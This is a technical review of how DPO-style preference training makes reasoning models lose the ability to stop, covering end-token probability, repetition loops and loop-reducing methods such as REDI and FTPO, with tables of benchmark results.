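Both SimPO runs collapsed, though the one with the larger beta collapsed later. SimPO removes the advantage that long responses get from having more tokens to sum, so that advantage can't be necessary for collapse.

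As beta approaches zero, the weight on each pair stops depending on the margin, and the loss simplifies to $-A_w + A_l$ up to a constant scale. Nothing then reduces the push on pairs the model already separates well. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, this version peaked at about 80.8% on MATH-500 and collapsed. REDI changes one thing:

$$L_{\text{REDI}} = -A_w + \alpha A_l$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the rejected trace, between 0 and 1. At 0, the loss is ordinary SFT on the chosen traces. With $\alpha$ at 0.8 and the same learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the run did not collapse.

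Rearranging the loss helps explain why:

$$L_{\text{REDI}} = \alpha\,(-A_w + A_l) + (1-\alpha)\,(-A_w)$$

At 0.8, this is equivalent to combining preference training that weights the chosen and rejected responses equally with SFT, in a ratio of four to one. REDI therefore contains an SFT term, similar to the one that restored most of Marco-o1 v2's missing answers. Yan and colleagues had earlier tried a related change to DPO, giving the rejected response a smaller beta than the chosen one.

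The next table gives the best checkpoint for each method, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 76.7% | 18.1% | 41.9% |
| DPO, beta 0.001 | 81.3% | 24.6% | 47.2% |
| SimPO, beta 2 | 81.1% | 24.8% | 47.2% |
| Equal weights ($\alpha = 1$) | 81.7% | 25.8% | 47.7% |
| REDI ($\alpha = 0.8$) | 81.7% | 27.3% | 48.3% |

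All four kinds of preference training improved the model, and the differences between them were much smaller than the improvement. REDI leads DPO by only 1.1 points on average, and the scores come from the best checkpoint, so they don't show any later collapse. REDI's clearer advantage is that it tolerates a learning rate five times the best rate for equal weights.

The rejected traces did help. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, accuracy stayed around the SFT level, and at 0.5 it peaked at about 79.8%. When REDI started from a model with five passes of SFT instead of three, it raised the average from 45.8% to 49.5%. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 48.6%.

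### From lost probability to endless output

Even in the stable REDI run, both chosen and rejected traces steadily lost probability while accuracy improved. On AIME 2024, the model's responses were slightly shorter than after SFT. It wrote "Wait" more often for a while, then returned to roughly its earlier rate. Likelihood displacement alone is therefore not enough to cause overlong outputs or missing answers.

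For the runs that collapsed, Xu and colleagues report log-probabilities, accuracy and step sizes, but not output lengths, how many responses hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, or how many repeated themselves. Accuracy could have fallen because of endless traces, nonsense, or wrong answers that ended normally, so any link between lost probability and endless output is an inference.

Squeezing is one plausible cause of looping. As probability concentrates on the most likely token, random sampling becomes more like greedy decoding, and Pipis and colleagues found the most looping under greedy decoding. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing "might" make a model keep repeating phrases. They show examples of this after DPO but don't measure how often it occurs.

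Fisch and colleagues derive repetition from DPO, but in a model that ignores word order and context. In that model, DPO moves probability from the chosen response to a sequence that repeats one token, the one whose count in the chosen response most exceeds its count in the rejected response. If "Wait" appeared 40 times in the chosen trace and 25 times in the rejected one, and no other token differed by as much, DPO would favour an output of "Wait" repeated. The derivation fixes the output length in advance, so it can't show that a model would fail to stop.

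Sampling from the collapsed checkpoints would show whether their responses ended. Tracking the probabilities of the closing marker and the end token during training would test the mechanism more directly, because averaging over a trace of thousands of tokens hides changes in these two.

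## Two measurements from other language models: a lost end token and a shared internal shift

Lai and colleagues measured DPO's effect on the end token, but only in chat models that write replies of about ten tokens. *ECHO* compares models' hidden vectors before and after preference training and attributes endless repetition to a change in those vectors. Neither study trained a model that writes long reasoning traces, so here they mainly show what to measure in such a model.

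### The end token after DPO on short replies

Lai and colleagues wanted a model that could talk with autistic children in therapy sessions without praising a wrong answer or dropping its question because the child changed the subject. They ran SFT on about 8,000 dialogues and then DPO on 912 pairs, with beta at 0.08 and three passes through the data. GPT-4.1 made each pair by editing a model's reply as little as possible to turn it from bad to good, or the reverse. Chosen replies averaged 16 Chinese characters and rejected ones 13.

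DPO reduced these faults as intended. On 182 test prompts, the share of replies free of them rose from 58% to 87% for the version built on Qwen2.5-7B, but the replies also became longer and more repetitive. In the table, a 4-gram is a run of four tokens, and TD-DPO is the group's modified version of DPO.

| Model | Average tokens | Replies of 30 tokens or more | Repeated 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
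| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 26.8 | 33.0% | 0.8% |
| After SFT | 9.5 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| After DPO | 17.8 | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| After TD-DPO | 7.8 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

These percentages correspond to 4 long replies after SFT and 19 after DPO. If the other 163 replies kept the SFT average, the 19 long ones would have averaged about 88 tokens, so a few very long replies could account for the whole increase. In one example, the DPO model corrected a child who had said that excavators have wings, then asked "What type of machine is it?" many times. The original Qwen model wrote more long replies but rarely repeated itself, so length alone isn't enough to identify the fault. On 1,989 turns of ordinary therapy dialogue, the share of long replies rose from 2.4% to 13.5%, so the problem extended beyond the kind of prompt in the pairs.

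To test whether the model had become worse at stopping, Lai and colleagues gave it the prompt and a complete reference reply, then measured the probability that the next token would be the end token. This probability was substantially lower after DPO than after SFT, though they plot the distributions without stating values. OTPO, another token-weighted method, also lowered it, and 9.9% of the OTPO model's replies were long.

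A low probability at that point might only mean that the DPO model would have added another sentence. The team therefore let each model continue for 16 more tokens under greedy decoding. The DPO model's end-token probability stayed below the SFT model's at every step, and it never reached 30% in more cases than the SFT model's did. Sixteen tokens is longer than a typical reply from the SFT model, so one extra sentence is not enough to explain the low probability.

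The difference in length between chosen and rejected replies may be part of the cause. Where a rejected reply ends and a nearly identical chosen reply continues, DPO makes the end token less likely and the next word more likely. When the team dropped the instruction to make few edits, chosen replies went from 27% to 50% longer than rejected ones, but the DPO model's average output grew only from 17.8 to 19.2 tokens.

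### Weights on the text that both replies share

TD-DPO doubles the weight of edited tokens in the rejected reply and halves the weight of shared ones. Lai and colleagues found that it changed the edited tokens about as much as DPO did but shifted the shared tokens less. They also tried several other weightings, which the next table lists by shared-token weight.

| Method | Weight in chosen reply | Weight in rejected reply | Average tokens | Repeated 4-grams |
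|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 | 1 | 17.8 | 4.13% |
| Both replies reweighted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 1.41% |
| Shared tokens masked | 0 | 0 | 9.3 | 0.45% |
| Only chosen reply reweighted | 0.5 | 1 | 17.2 | 5.28% |
| Only rejected reply reweighted (TD-DPO) | 1 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 0.33% |

When the weights are equal in both replies, repetition falls as the weight on shared tokens falls. With unequal weights, the direction of the inequality matters. Write $c$ for the weight on shared tokens in the chosen reply, $r$ for the weight in the rejected one, and $d_t$ for the log-ratio of a single token. An opening of $k$ tokens that both replies share then contributes

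$$(c - r)\sum_{t=1}^{k} d_t$$

to the gap between the two log-ratios. In plain DPO this is zero, which is why masking the shared prefix should have made no difference to the DPO loss in Marco-o1 v2. In TD-DPO the factor is +0.5, so training makes the shared opening more likely, much as a small SFT term would. When only the chosen reply is reweighted, the factor is −0.5, and training lowers the probability of text that belongs in a good reply.

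Lai and colleagues attribute the poor result in that case to strong updates on the chosen reply. That explanation seems wrong, because halving the weight of shared tokens, as they do in that case, makes those updates weaker. If the end token counts as shared text, roughly the same arithmetic applies to it, although the two replies have diverged by the time it appears.

So far, the lost end token and the repetition have only been shown to be correlated. A direct test would be to manually raise the end token's score in the DPO model and check whether the runaway replies stop. The figures for the different weightings also come from one base model, with one reported result per weighting.

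### A small change in stopping, over thousands of tokens

A lower chance of stopping does little harm when replies are short. If the chance at each token falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 40, the average reply grows from 10 tokens to 40, and practically none reaches a budget of 8,000. A reasoning model's outputs use far more of the budget, so the same fourfold cut causes many more of them to reach the limit.

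Let $h$ be the chance of stopping at each token. The share of outputs still unfinished after $N$ tokens is

$$S = (1-h)^N \approx e^{-hN}$$

If $h$ were 1 in 1,000, outputs would average 1,000 tokens, and about 0.03% of them would be unfinished after 8,000 tokens. If $h$ were 1 in 4,000, about 13.5% would be unfinished at that point.

A constant chance of stopping is a simplification. *The Coupling Tax* notes that the lengths of large models' reasoning traces have a heavy tail, meaning that the longer a trace has run, the less likely it is to end soon. Loops could contribute to this, because Pipis and colleagues describe the probability of continuing a repetition as rising the longer it goes on. The chance of stopping also varies within a trace and should be highest once the model has settled on an answer.

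The calculation can do without a constant chance if DPO divides the chance of stopping by the same factor $k$ at every point. The unfinished share then rises from $S$ to about $S^{1/k}$, and

$$k \approx \frac{\ln S_{\text{before}}}{\ln S_{\text{after}}}$$

The token budget cancels out of this formula, so we can apply it to Marco-o1 v2, whose budget is unknown. If we assume that every missing answer is an unfinished output, the published no-answer rates imply a $k$ of 2.0 on AIME, 2.2 on GSM8K and 2.5 on MATH. The implied $k$ is much higher for instruction following, at between 43 and 56, and for Blocksworld, at 61.

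AIME had a far higher no-answer rate than GSM8K after DPO, but both rates are consistent with the chance of stopping being roughly halved. The maths tests seem to show one mild, fairly uniform effect, and the other tests a much more severe one. These estimates are rough because each test mixes prompts with very different chances of stopping, and some missing answers may have been formatting failures.

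### Measuring the stopping decision in a reasoning model

A reasoning model has to produce the closing marker and later the end token, so both need measuring. The simplest method would be to take traces that the SFT model finished, cut each one just before its closing marker, and compare the marker's probability there before and after DPO. A lower probability after DPO would mean that DPO had damaged the stopping decision. If the probability held steady but the model's own outputs still ran on, the problem would arise earlier, because the model no longer reaches a point where stopping is natural.

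*ThinkBrake* (2025) shortens reasoning by comparing the log-probability of the closing marker with that of the most likely next token as the model writes. It inserts the marker when the gap becomes small, assuming that the gap narrows as productive reasoning ends. Nobody appears to have published measurements of this gap for a reasoning model before and after DPO.

The closest measurement comes from a different kind of training. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen3 base model answer maths problems while a larger Qwen3 model, with its thinking mode off, scored every token. The small model's answers grew longer until many reached the 7,168-token limit, often with the correct solution near the beginning. Meanwhile, the probability the small model gave the end token at the last position of each output fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero. Truncation itself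 explains part of that fall, because an output cut off at the limit rarely ends at a natural stopping point.

A later intervention gives better evidence that stopping was the problem. The small model ended its answers with one end token and the larger model with another, so training penalised the small model whenever it used its own end token. When Yang and colleagues changed the training signal to treat both tokens as the same action, output lengths stayed much closer to the larger model's. Just setting the software to stop at either token didn't help, because the small model gave the larger model's end token a probability of about one in a hundred billion.

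A mismatch like this is easy to rule out before blaming DPO by checking that the training responses end with the token the trained model uses to stop. But it doesn't explain every case. In K2-Horizon-7B, another model that Yang and colleagues trained this way, the probability of stopping collapsed late in training even with the correction. They did not establish the cause.

### A shift that the loss barely registers

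The main experiments in *ECHO* use a ranking loss that compares each response's average log-probability per token with that of every response ranked below it. The loss is like SimPO's but without the target margin. The training data were mostly lists of four responses about driving, ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be.

After 504 training steps, Llama-2-7B scored the best response highest on 99.5% of unseen lists. But 96% of the text it generated was degenerate, and almost all of it repeated the fragment "textt".

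To find out why, the researchers took the model's final hidden vector after training and subtracted the one from before training, at every position of the rejected responses. The average of these differences is the shared shift, $b$. For a token with vector $w_v$, the shift adds the same amount, $w_v \cdot b$, to its score at every position.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original model's top next token leads "textt" by 20 points at some position. If the shift raises "textt" by 10 points relative to the top token, the output looks normal. If it raises "textt" by 25 points, "textt" leads by 5 and is about 150 times as likely as the original top token. The original leads at other positions may be 17 or 22 points, so the same shift puts "textt" ahead there too, including where the end token should come. The model then writes "textt" until it reaches its token limit.

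The study defines the dose as the ratio of the gain to the original lead, which is 25/20 in this example. Across 510 snapshots from training, the repeated token never led at more than half of positions while the median dose was below one. A dose above one doesn't always lead to collapse. In Llama-3.2-3B, the dose reached 2.75 for the ordinary token "e", but the model's text stayed nearly as fluent as before.

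This shift barely changes the loss because it moves chosen and rejected responses in almost the same direction. In four runs that collapsed, adding the shift to the original model lowered the average per-token log-probability of both kinds of response by 15 to 65, but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. This is an extreme case of likelihood displacement whose cause has been measured inside the model.

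Fourteen of the 17 base models collapsed within six times the original training budget. This uses a broad definition of collapse, in which either most of the generated samples are degenerate or one token takes most of the probability that training removed from other tokens. Three of the fourteen (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and OLMo-2-7B) met only the second condition, with fewer than a quarter of their samples visibly broken. Two others cycled through forms of the word "collision" or "crash" instead of settling on a single token.

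### Adding and removing the shift

The evidence that the shift is a cause comes from interventions. The researchers took the shift from a collapsed model and added it to the hidden vectors of an untrained copy. The same token then dominated on every test prompt, which did not happen with random vectors of equal length. When they added only the position-specific changes, without the shared part, the token rarely dominated.

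Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the scores during generation reduced the collapsed Llama-2 model's degenerate outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. Blocking only the repeated token left 22% of outputs degenerate, because another rare token replaced it. The repaired model wrote normal text but not in the required answer format, which it had never learned.

In another run, they subtracted the shift on the rejected side during training to keep it out of the loss. The shift still grew to most of its previous length, but it no longer favoured any one token, and Llama-2 didn't collapse.

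### An SFT term protects only the answer

Adding an SFT term on the chosen response did not prevent the internal change. On Llama-2, after three times the original training budget, one rare token still received 71% of the probability that training had removed from other tokens.

However, only 2% of the visible outputs were degenerate. *ECHO* reports that where the SFT term prevents immediate collapse, the dominant token moves to the positions after the answer, which the term does not train. Such a model can write a good answer and stop, but the end token is especially important because missing it leads to repetition. This fits the partial success of the SFT term in Marco-o1 v2, although nobody has looked for a similar shift there.

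### Ordinary DPO grew the shift without collapsing

The researchers also compared different losses on pairs from UltraFeedback. In this table, the budget is shown as a multiple of the original budget, and the last column shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's output above its starting model's. All runs use Llama-2-7B except the one that starts from an SFT model, which uses Llama-3-8B.

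| Loss | Budget | Length of shift | Dose | Degenerate samples | Preferred to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 84 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with reference model | 3× | 91 | 4.53 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 3× | 85 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, starting from an SFT model | 3× | 77 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO, beta 0.1 | 1× | 14 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
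| DPO, beta 0.1 | 3× | 44 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Under DPO, the internal shift tripled in length between the two budgets but hardly favoured any single token, and generation stayed intact. DPO's reference model can't be the reason, since adding a reference model to the per-token loss didn't help.

*ECHO* attributes the difference to how large a gap each loss requires. The weight on a pair falls below 1% once the scaled margin reaches 5. For the per-token loss with beta at 0.12, that requires a gap of 5/0.12, or about 42, in average per-token log-probability. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so with beta at 0.1 it requires a total gap of 50. Over the average response of 182 tokens, that is less than 0.3 per token, far too little to overturn leads of around 17.

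This can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also ran DPO with beta as low as 0.0003, where the same formula gives a gap of about 92 per token, more than the per-token loss requires. Even so, the dose didn't exceed one in any DPO run. Something else about summed scores appears to protect the model, which makes it even harder to extend the collapse result to DPO.

Long traces further reduce the gap required per token. With beta at 0.1 and responses of 10,000 tokens, DPO requires a gap of only 0.005 per token. Even with beta at 0.001, the setting of the DPO run that collapsed in Reinforcement Distillation, it requires only 0.5. The SimPO runs that collapsed there required gaps of about 1 and 3, but in the table above, SimPO from an SFT model required a gap of 3 without one token becoming dominant. This kind of shift is therefore unlikely to have caused those collapses. It is a more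 plausible cause for the version that gave both traces equal weight, because that loss never stops widening the gap.

Counting only repetition would also miss a problem with the SimPO run that started from an SFT model. None of its samples were degenerate, but reward models preferred them to the SFT model's samples on only a third of prompts.

### What the shift might look like in a reasoning model

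Researchers can find the shift using only the model before and after DPO and a set of responses to run through both. In a reasoning model, they would examine the scores of "Wait", the closing marker and the end token. A dose above one for some token at most positions would suggest the same kind of collapse.

A much smaller shift could do harm without making the model repeat one token. If the closing marker scored one point higher than "Wait" at the end of a typical trace, a shift that raised "Wait" by two points relative to the marker would keep the model reasoning. Elsewhere in the trace, where "Wait" scores 10 or 20 points below other words, the same shift would change almost nothing, so the output would still look like reasoning.

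Subtracting the shift during generation would test this idea. If a model that had stopped answering then finished its traces again, the shared shift would be a cause of the failure. If it didn't, the cause would more likely be changes at particular positions, such as a lower probability for the closing marker only after a finished solution. Nobody appears to have run this test on a reasoning model.

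## CantoneseLLM v2 and Jais 3: preference training that helped models stop

DPO halved the share of responses that ran to the token limit in a 30-billion-parameter Cantonese model, whereas Marco-o1 v2 stopped giving answers after DPO. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a beta of 0.1, no SFT term and chosen responses much longer than the rejected ones. On a simple reading of length sensitivity, this setup should have increased that share.

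### Loops in one model, empty reasoning in the other

The team adapted two Qwen3 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, about 3 billion of which are used for each token. After further pre-training on Cantonese text, they enabled both models to follow instructions by adding the weight difference between Alibaba's chat and base versions. SFT then taught the models translation, data curation and reasoning in Cantonese, but it lowered their average scores on a set of multiple-choice tests, from 74.4% to 61.9% for the 30B model and from 69.5% to 49.0% for the 8B model.

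The 30B model hit the 16,384-token limit on 24.9% of its 31,126 test responses. About two thirds of all responses finished within 1,000 tokens, and only 0.1% ended between 4,000 and 8,000, so a somewhat larger limit would probably have let few of the cut-off responses finish. By a rough calculation, the responses that hit the limit accounted for over 90% of all the tokens the model generated.

In most of these responses, the model reached the right answer early, then repeatedly reconsidered it with phrases such as "but wait" and "maybe the problem is that", only to reach the same conclusion. On one algebra question, it had the correct answer within 7,000 tokens and was still reasoning at nearly 16,000.

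The 8B model hit the limit on only 2.7% of responses, but it often wrote no reasoning. When the team sampled its responses to 60,850 training prompts, 64.5% had an empty reasoning block. The team had removed the reasoning from a quarter of the SFT examples to preserve the model's ability to answer directly, and the model learned to leave the block empty too often.

### How the preference pairs treated a loop

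For each of those prompts, the SFT model wrote four responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them on relevance, completeness of the trace, completeness of the answer, use of natural Cantonese and overall quality. The team combined most of these scores with a separate language check and the lengths of the trace and answer. The best response was paired as the chosen one with the worst as the rejected one, but only if the best had the longer final answer. This gave 14,679 pairs for the 30B model.

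The scoring has no explicit criterion for loops or failure to stop. But a trace that never closes has no final answer, so it should get the lowest score for answer completeness, which carries as much weight as overall quality. If the code counts the answer in an unclosed trace as empty, the length rule also keeps every such trace from being chosen, because an empty answer can't be longer than the answer in another response.

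Some looping responses probably ended up on the rejected side, but not many. Rejected traces averaged 766 tokens, so at most 9% of them could have reached 8,192. Cheng and colleagues describe the 30B model's rejected responses as ordinary, well-formed text. Even a few hundred looping responses could have helped, but in most pairs both responses finished.

The longer answers in the chosen responses may also have helped. In the 30B pairs, the average chosen response had 1,124 tokens of reasoning and 1,861 of answer, compared with 766 and 880 for the rejected one. The chosen responses were 81% longer in total, and nearly three quarters of the extra tokens were in the answer. A model must close its reasoning before it can write an answer, so training it to prefer long answers might make it more likely to close its reasoning, but the team did not test this.

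### Fewer endless traces after DPO

The next table shows the 30B model's results from just before SFT to just after DPO. MMLU is a large set of exam questions in English.

| Measure | Before SFT | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses at the token limit | not given | 24.9% | 12.5% |
| Reasoning never closed | not given | 24.4% | 11.6% |
| MMLU responses at the token limit | about 4% | 33.7% | 7.9% |
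| Answers consisting of a bare option letter | 99% | 70% | 10% |
| MMLU score | 80.7% | 57.8% | 73.7% |
| Average score | 74.4% | 61.9% | 64.2% |

Almost all of the improvement in stopping seems to have come on MMLU. If the team used all 14,042 questions in its standard test set, MMLU responses that reached the limit fell from about 4,730 to 1,110, while those on the other tests, which are mostly Chinese and Cantonese, fell only from about 3,020 to 2,780 (18% to 16%). It is unclear why DPO helped so much less on those tests.

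DPO also made typical reasoning longer. On eight test prompts, the 30B model's average trace grew from 158 to 322 tokens. Average length is therefore a poor guide to whether a model stops, because typical traces can get longer even as fewer traces run on endlessly.

On average, the chosen responses gained probability during training, so they avoided likelihood displacement. DPO's implicit reward, which is positive when a response has gained probability since the start of training, rose to about 95 for the chosen responses in both models. For the rejected responses, it levelled off at about 23 in the 30B model and fell to about −76 in the 8B model. In Reinforcement Distillation, by contrast, both chosen and rejected traces lost probability, even in a stable run. The Cantonese pairs came from the model being trained, which may have helped, but the two projects differ in too many other ways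 to tell.

In 88% of the 8B model's preference pairs, one response had reasoning and the other had none, so the pairs trained directly against missing reasoning. After DPO, the model wrote reasoning on all eight test prompts, up from two, and its average score rose from 49.0% to 59.2%. Cheng and colleagues ran each post-training stage only once per model size, so a second run might have given different results.

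### Finished answers in the wrong format

The model is instructed to answer the multiple-choice questions with only a letter. The 30B model did so 99% of the time before SFT, but only 10% of the time after DPO. The grading software looks for a letter at the start, so a response such as "B, because..." could still score, but one that opened with an explanation might not.

On 84 questions about Hong Kong law, the 30B model's score fell from 89.29% (75 correct answers) to 77.38% (65). Cheng and colleagues attribute the fall to 29 responses that did not begin with an option letter. The other 55 responses could account for at most 55 of the 65 correct answers, so at least ten of the 29 must have been marked correct, evidently because the software found some answers later in the text. Bad formatting could explain the net loss of ten correct answers, but the count of 29 overstates its effect.

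Cheng and colleagues blame the way they built the pairs, which rewarded long answers and gave no credit for following instructions. A bare letter could never beat a longer answer, even when the prompt clearly asked for only a letter. The judge also received only the user's last message, while the tests put the letter-only instruction in the system prompt, a separate message that comes first. A response could therefore ignore instructions in the system prompt without losing points.

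DPO thus reduced the number of answers missing because the model never stopped reasoning, but probably increased the number missing because of bad formatting. DeepDistill-32B's drop on IFEval may be a similar case.

### Reinforcement learning after DPO

Cheng and colleagues next used reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. A response received no reward unless it began with exactly one non-empty reasoning block, so a response with an unclosed trace presumably received none. The reward also favoured traces of 100 to 1,300 characters and answers of 30 to 500, which worked against the tendency towards long answers that the model had learned from DPO.

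The first stage used only grade-school maths and did not stop endless reasoning on harder problems. When the team tried the 30B model on coding tasks, 4,520 of 11,364 attempts (39.8%) hit the 16,384-token limit without producing a program. Cheng and colleagues call this runaway reasoning and doubt a higher limit would help. Among the attempts that did produce a program, 41.6% solved the problem.

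The second stage covered six kinds of task, including coding and instruction following. The 30B model's average score rose to 73.2%, close to its level before SFT, and its average trace on the eight test prompts fell to 155 tokens. Some responses still ran to the limit during this stage. The scores don't show how much of the recovery came from closed traces, better formatting or better reasoning.

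### Always rejecting the loop

Liquid AI, which builds small models for phones and laptops, deliberately included looping responses in the preference data for *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (January 2026). The SFT model wrote five responses to each prompt by random sampling and one by greedy decoding, which tends to produce more loops. The response with the highest judge score became the chosen one. If any response looped, it became the rejected one, whatever its score.

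The share of responses with loops was 14.98% after SFT and 4.32% after DPO. Reinforcement learning, which penalised repeated word sequences early in training, lowered it to 0.36%. DPO cut the share by about 70% in a model much smaller than Marco-o1 v2, so small size alone doesn't make DPO harmful to stopping. The obvious difference is that the preference pairs for Marco-o1 v2 contained none of that model's own failures.

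Ordinary DPO is still an imprecise way to discourage loops. After a few repetitions, a model predicts each repeated token with near certainty, so training barely changes those tokens' scores. Much of the reduction in probability may therefore fall on the text before the loop, which could be good reasoning.

### Three causes of repetition loops

Liquid AI later developed a recipe called Antidoom, which trains only the token where a loop begins. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) explains loops by three causes that work together:

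- **Overtrained tokens.** Training makes some words, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", likely in many contexts. A model that is unsure how to continue falls back on them and restarts the same line of thought.
- **Reinforcement from context.** Each repetition makes the next one more likely, until the repeated tokens have probabilities close to 1.
- **Low-temperature sampling.** Under greedy decoding, the model has no chance of leaving the loop by luck. Once the repetition is strong enough, even higher temperatures may not help.

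Loops begin with more varied words than the first cause might suggest. In an early version of Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model, " the" began 11.4% of loops, more than any other word, while "Alternatively", "Wait" and " But" together began 8.2%. These counts don't show that the words caused the loops, since " the" is common everywhere. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic models, gives better evidence for the role of temperature. After SFT, the family's 7B model looped in 18.8% of responses at a temperature of 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6.

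### Training a single token

Final token preference optimisation (FTPO), the method behind Antidoom, builds its preference data from the model's own loops. The developers sample responses at low temperature and look for text that repeats at least four times in a row over at least 60 characters. They use the token that starts the first repetition as the rejected token, and up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions at that point as the chosen tokens.

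If a trace finishes a check and then starts it again with "Wait", FTPO keeps the text before "Wait" and makes that word less likely there than alternatives such as "Thus" or "So". It doesn't use the thousands of tokens that follow, so the length of the loop doesn't affect the size of the update.

Write $z_r$ for the model's score for the rejected token, $z_c$ for its score for one of the chosen tokens, and $C$ for the set of chosen tokens. The preference part of the loss in *Jais 3* is

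$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} w_c \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,2-(z_c-z_r)}\big), \qquad w_c = \min\!\Big(1,\; \max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{2-(z_c-z_r)}{2}\Big)\Big)$$

If "Wait" scores 12 and "Thus" scores 11 (invented numbers), the weight $w_c$ is 1. When "Thus" leads by one point, the weight is 0.5. When it leads by two points, which makes it about seven times as likely as "Wait", the weight is zero and the push stops. DPO's weight, by contrast, never reaches zero.

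A second part of the loss penalises changes to other tokens' scores. The chosen and rejected tokens' scores can change by up to half a point without penalty, and the loss penalises larger changes to them less than changes to the rest of the vocabulary. This guards against the problem in the "No" and "Never" example, where most of the lost probability went to "Yes". In FTPO, "Yes" would be outside the pair, so raising its score would increase the loss.

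The developers also balance the training data so that a few common words don't dominate. Liquid AI warns that suppressing words like "Wait" too strongly harms reasoning, and that training for too long often creates new loops. It reports that stopping training when about 35% of the chosen tokens had become more likely than the rejected one typically cut loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%, with little damage to the model. Such a small share can be enough under greedy decoding, because the model won't pick the token that starts the loop if even one alternative is more likely.

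### Loop rates before and after

FTPO reduced the looping rate of Liquid AI's 2.6B model from 10.2% to 1.4% on hard maths and coding prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B, the rate fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. These rates aren't directly comparable with Liquid AI's DPO result, which came from a different model and set of prompts.

*Jais 3* provides a larger test. Its models start from those of *K2-Horizon* (2026), whose developers had used FTPO on two small models because training on long tasks made them prone to loops. The Jais team applied FTPO to all six model sizes between SFT and reinforcement learning, with roughly 11,000 examples per model. They then sampled 9,183 responses per model at each stage, with a budget of 22,000 tokens, on prompts not used for training.

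| Model | Loops after SFT | Loops after FTPO | Loops after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7B | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7B | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32B | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36B | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375B | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Average | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

FTPO reduced looping at every model size, although the 375B model had fewer loops to begin with and improved by a smaller factor. It also raised the 7B model's average score on Arabic tests by about two points. The later reinforcement learning gave no reward for maths or code responses that hit the token limit, and it penalised repetition in instruction-following tasks. This training lowered the loop rate further in all six models.

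The Jais team measured success with the same loop detector they had used to build the training data. The detector misses outputs that repeatedly express self-doubt in new words, so the loop rate does not measure how often the model fails to give an answer.

### Outputs that no longer loop but still don't end

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also checked whether outputs ended. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with FTPO and tested it on 400 prompts. Liquid AI's detector found loops in 181 outputs before training and none afterwards. But only 68 of the responses to those 181 prompts now ended on their own, while the other 113 still ran to the token limit. Across all 400 prompts, the number of responses that ended on their own rose from 95 to 189.

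Some of the 113 may have needed more tokens, while others may have repeated the same ideas in different words. FTPO directly trains the closing marker or end token only if one of them is among the chosen alternatives, so it can stop a model from entering one loop without teaching it when to finish.

Lazaridis and colleagues took this result from a checkpoint saved early in training. After a full pass through the data, loops returned in 26 of the 400 outputs and six of seven capability scores dropped sharply. The method also gave no net improvement on Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which looped in 18 of 96 test outputs both before and after training. They had only 2,080 training pairs for that model.

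*qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, posted on Hugging Face by a user called jiguack, reports a smaller effect on loops in Qwen3.5-9B. On 153 maths problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, loops fell from 57.5% to 34.0%, while accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.9%. Before training, the model gave the correct answer to 18 of these problems but kept rechecking it until it reached the limit. One response went through the same 228-word cycle 71 times. Such a cycle is probably too long for the detector in *Jais 3*, which looks for repeating units of up to 1,024 characters, so jiguack added training pairs for this kind of rechecking.

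## Shorter chosen traces and Olmo 3: how the training pairs steer length

Liquid AI and the Jais team used preference training to stop loops. Developers can also use it to shorten reasoning in general, by pairing a short correct trace (chosen) with a long one (rejected). This usually works, and some models now write half as much with little loss of accuracy. But in some runs, pairs that favour short responses have made outputs longer.

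### The shortest correct trace against the longest

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce Length Controlled Preference Optimization (LCPO) in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*. They had two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, write 16 responses to each of 1,389 maths problems. When they ranked the responses to each problem by length, the shorter ones were about equally accurate and only the longer ones were less accurate. They don't think length caused the errors, since models tend to write more on problems they get wrong.

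For training, they kept only problems that the model had solved in all 16 attempts, 988 of them for the 7B model. The shortest response became the chosen one and the longest the rejected one. Both are correct, so the pairs say nothing about correctness. Each run lasted 50 steps and used 400 pairs. These are the 7B model's results:

| Method | Learning rate | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
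|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 92.2% | 4,223 | 91.8% | 1,677 |
| SFT on chosen traces | $10^{-5}$ | 91.0% | 3,844 | 89.4% | 805 |
| DPO, beta 0.1 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 92.0% | 2,823 | 92.8% | 1,059 |
| SimPO | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 91.8% | 3,750 | 92.9% | 1,687 |
| LCPO | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 91.4% | 2,033 | 93.0% | 796 |

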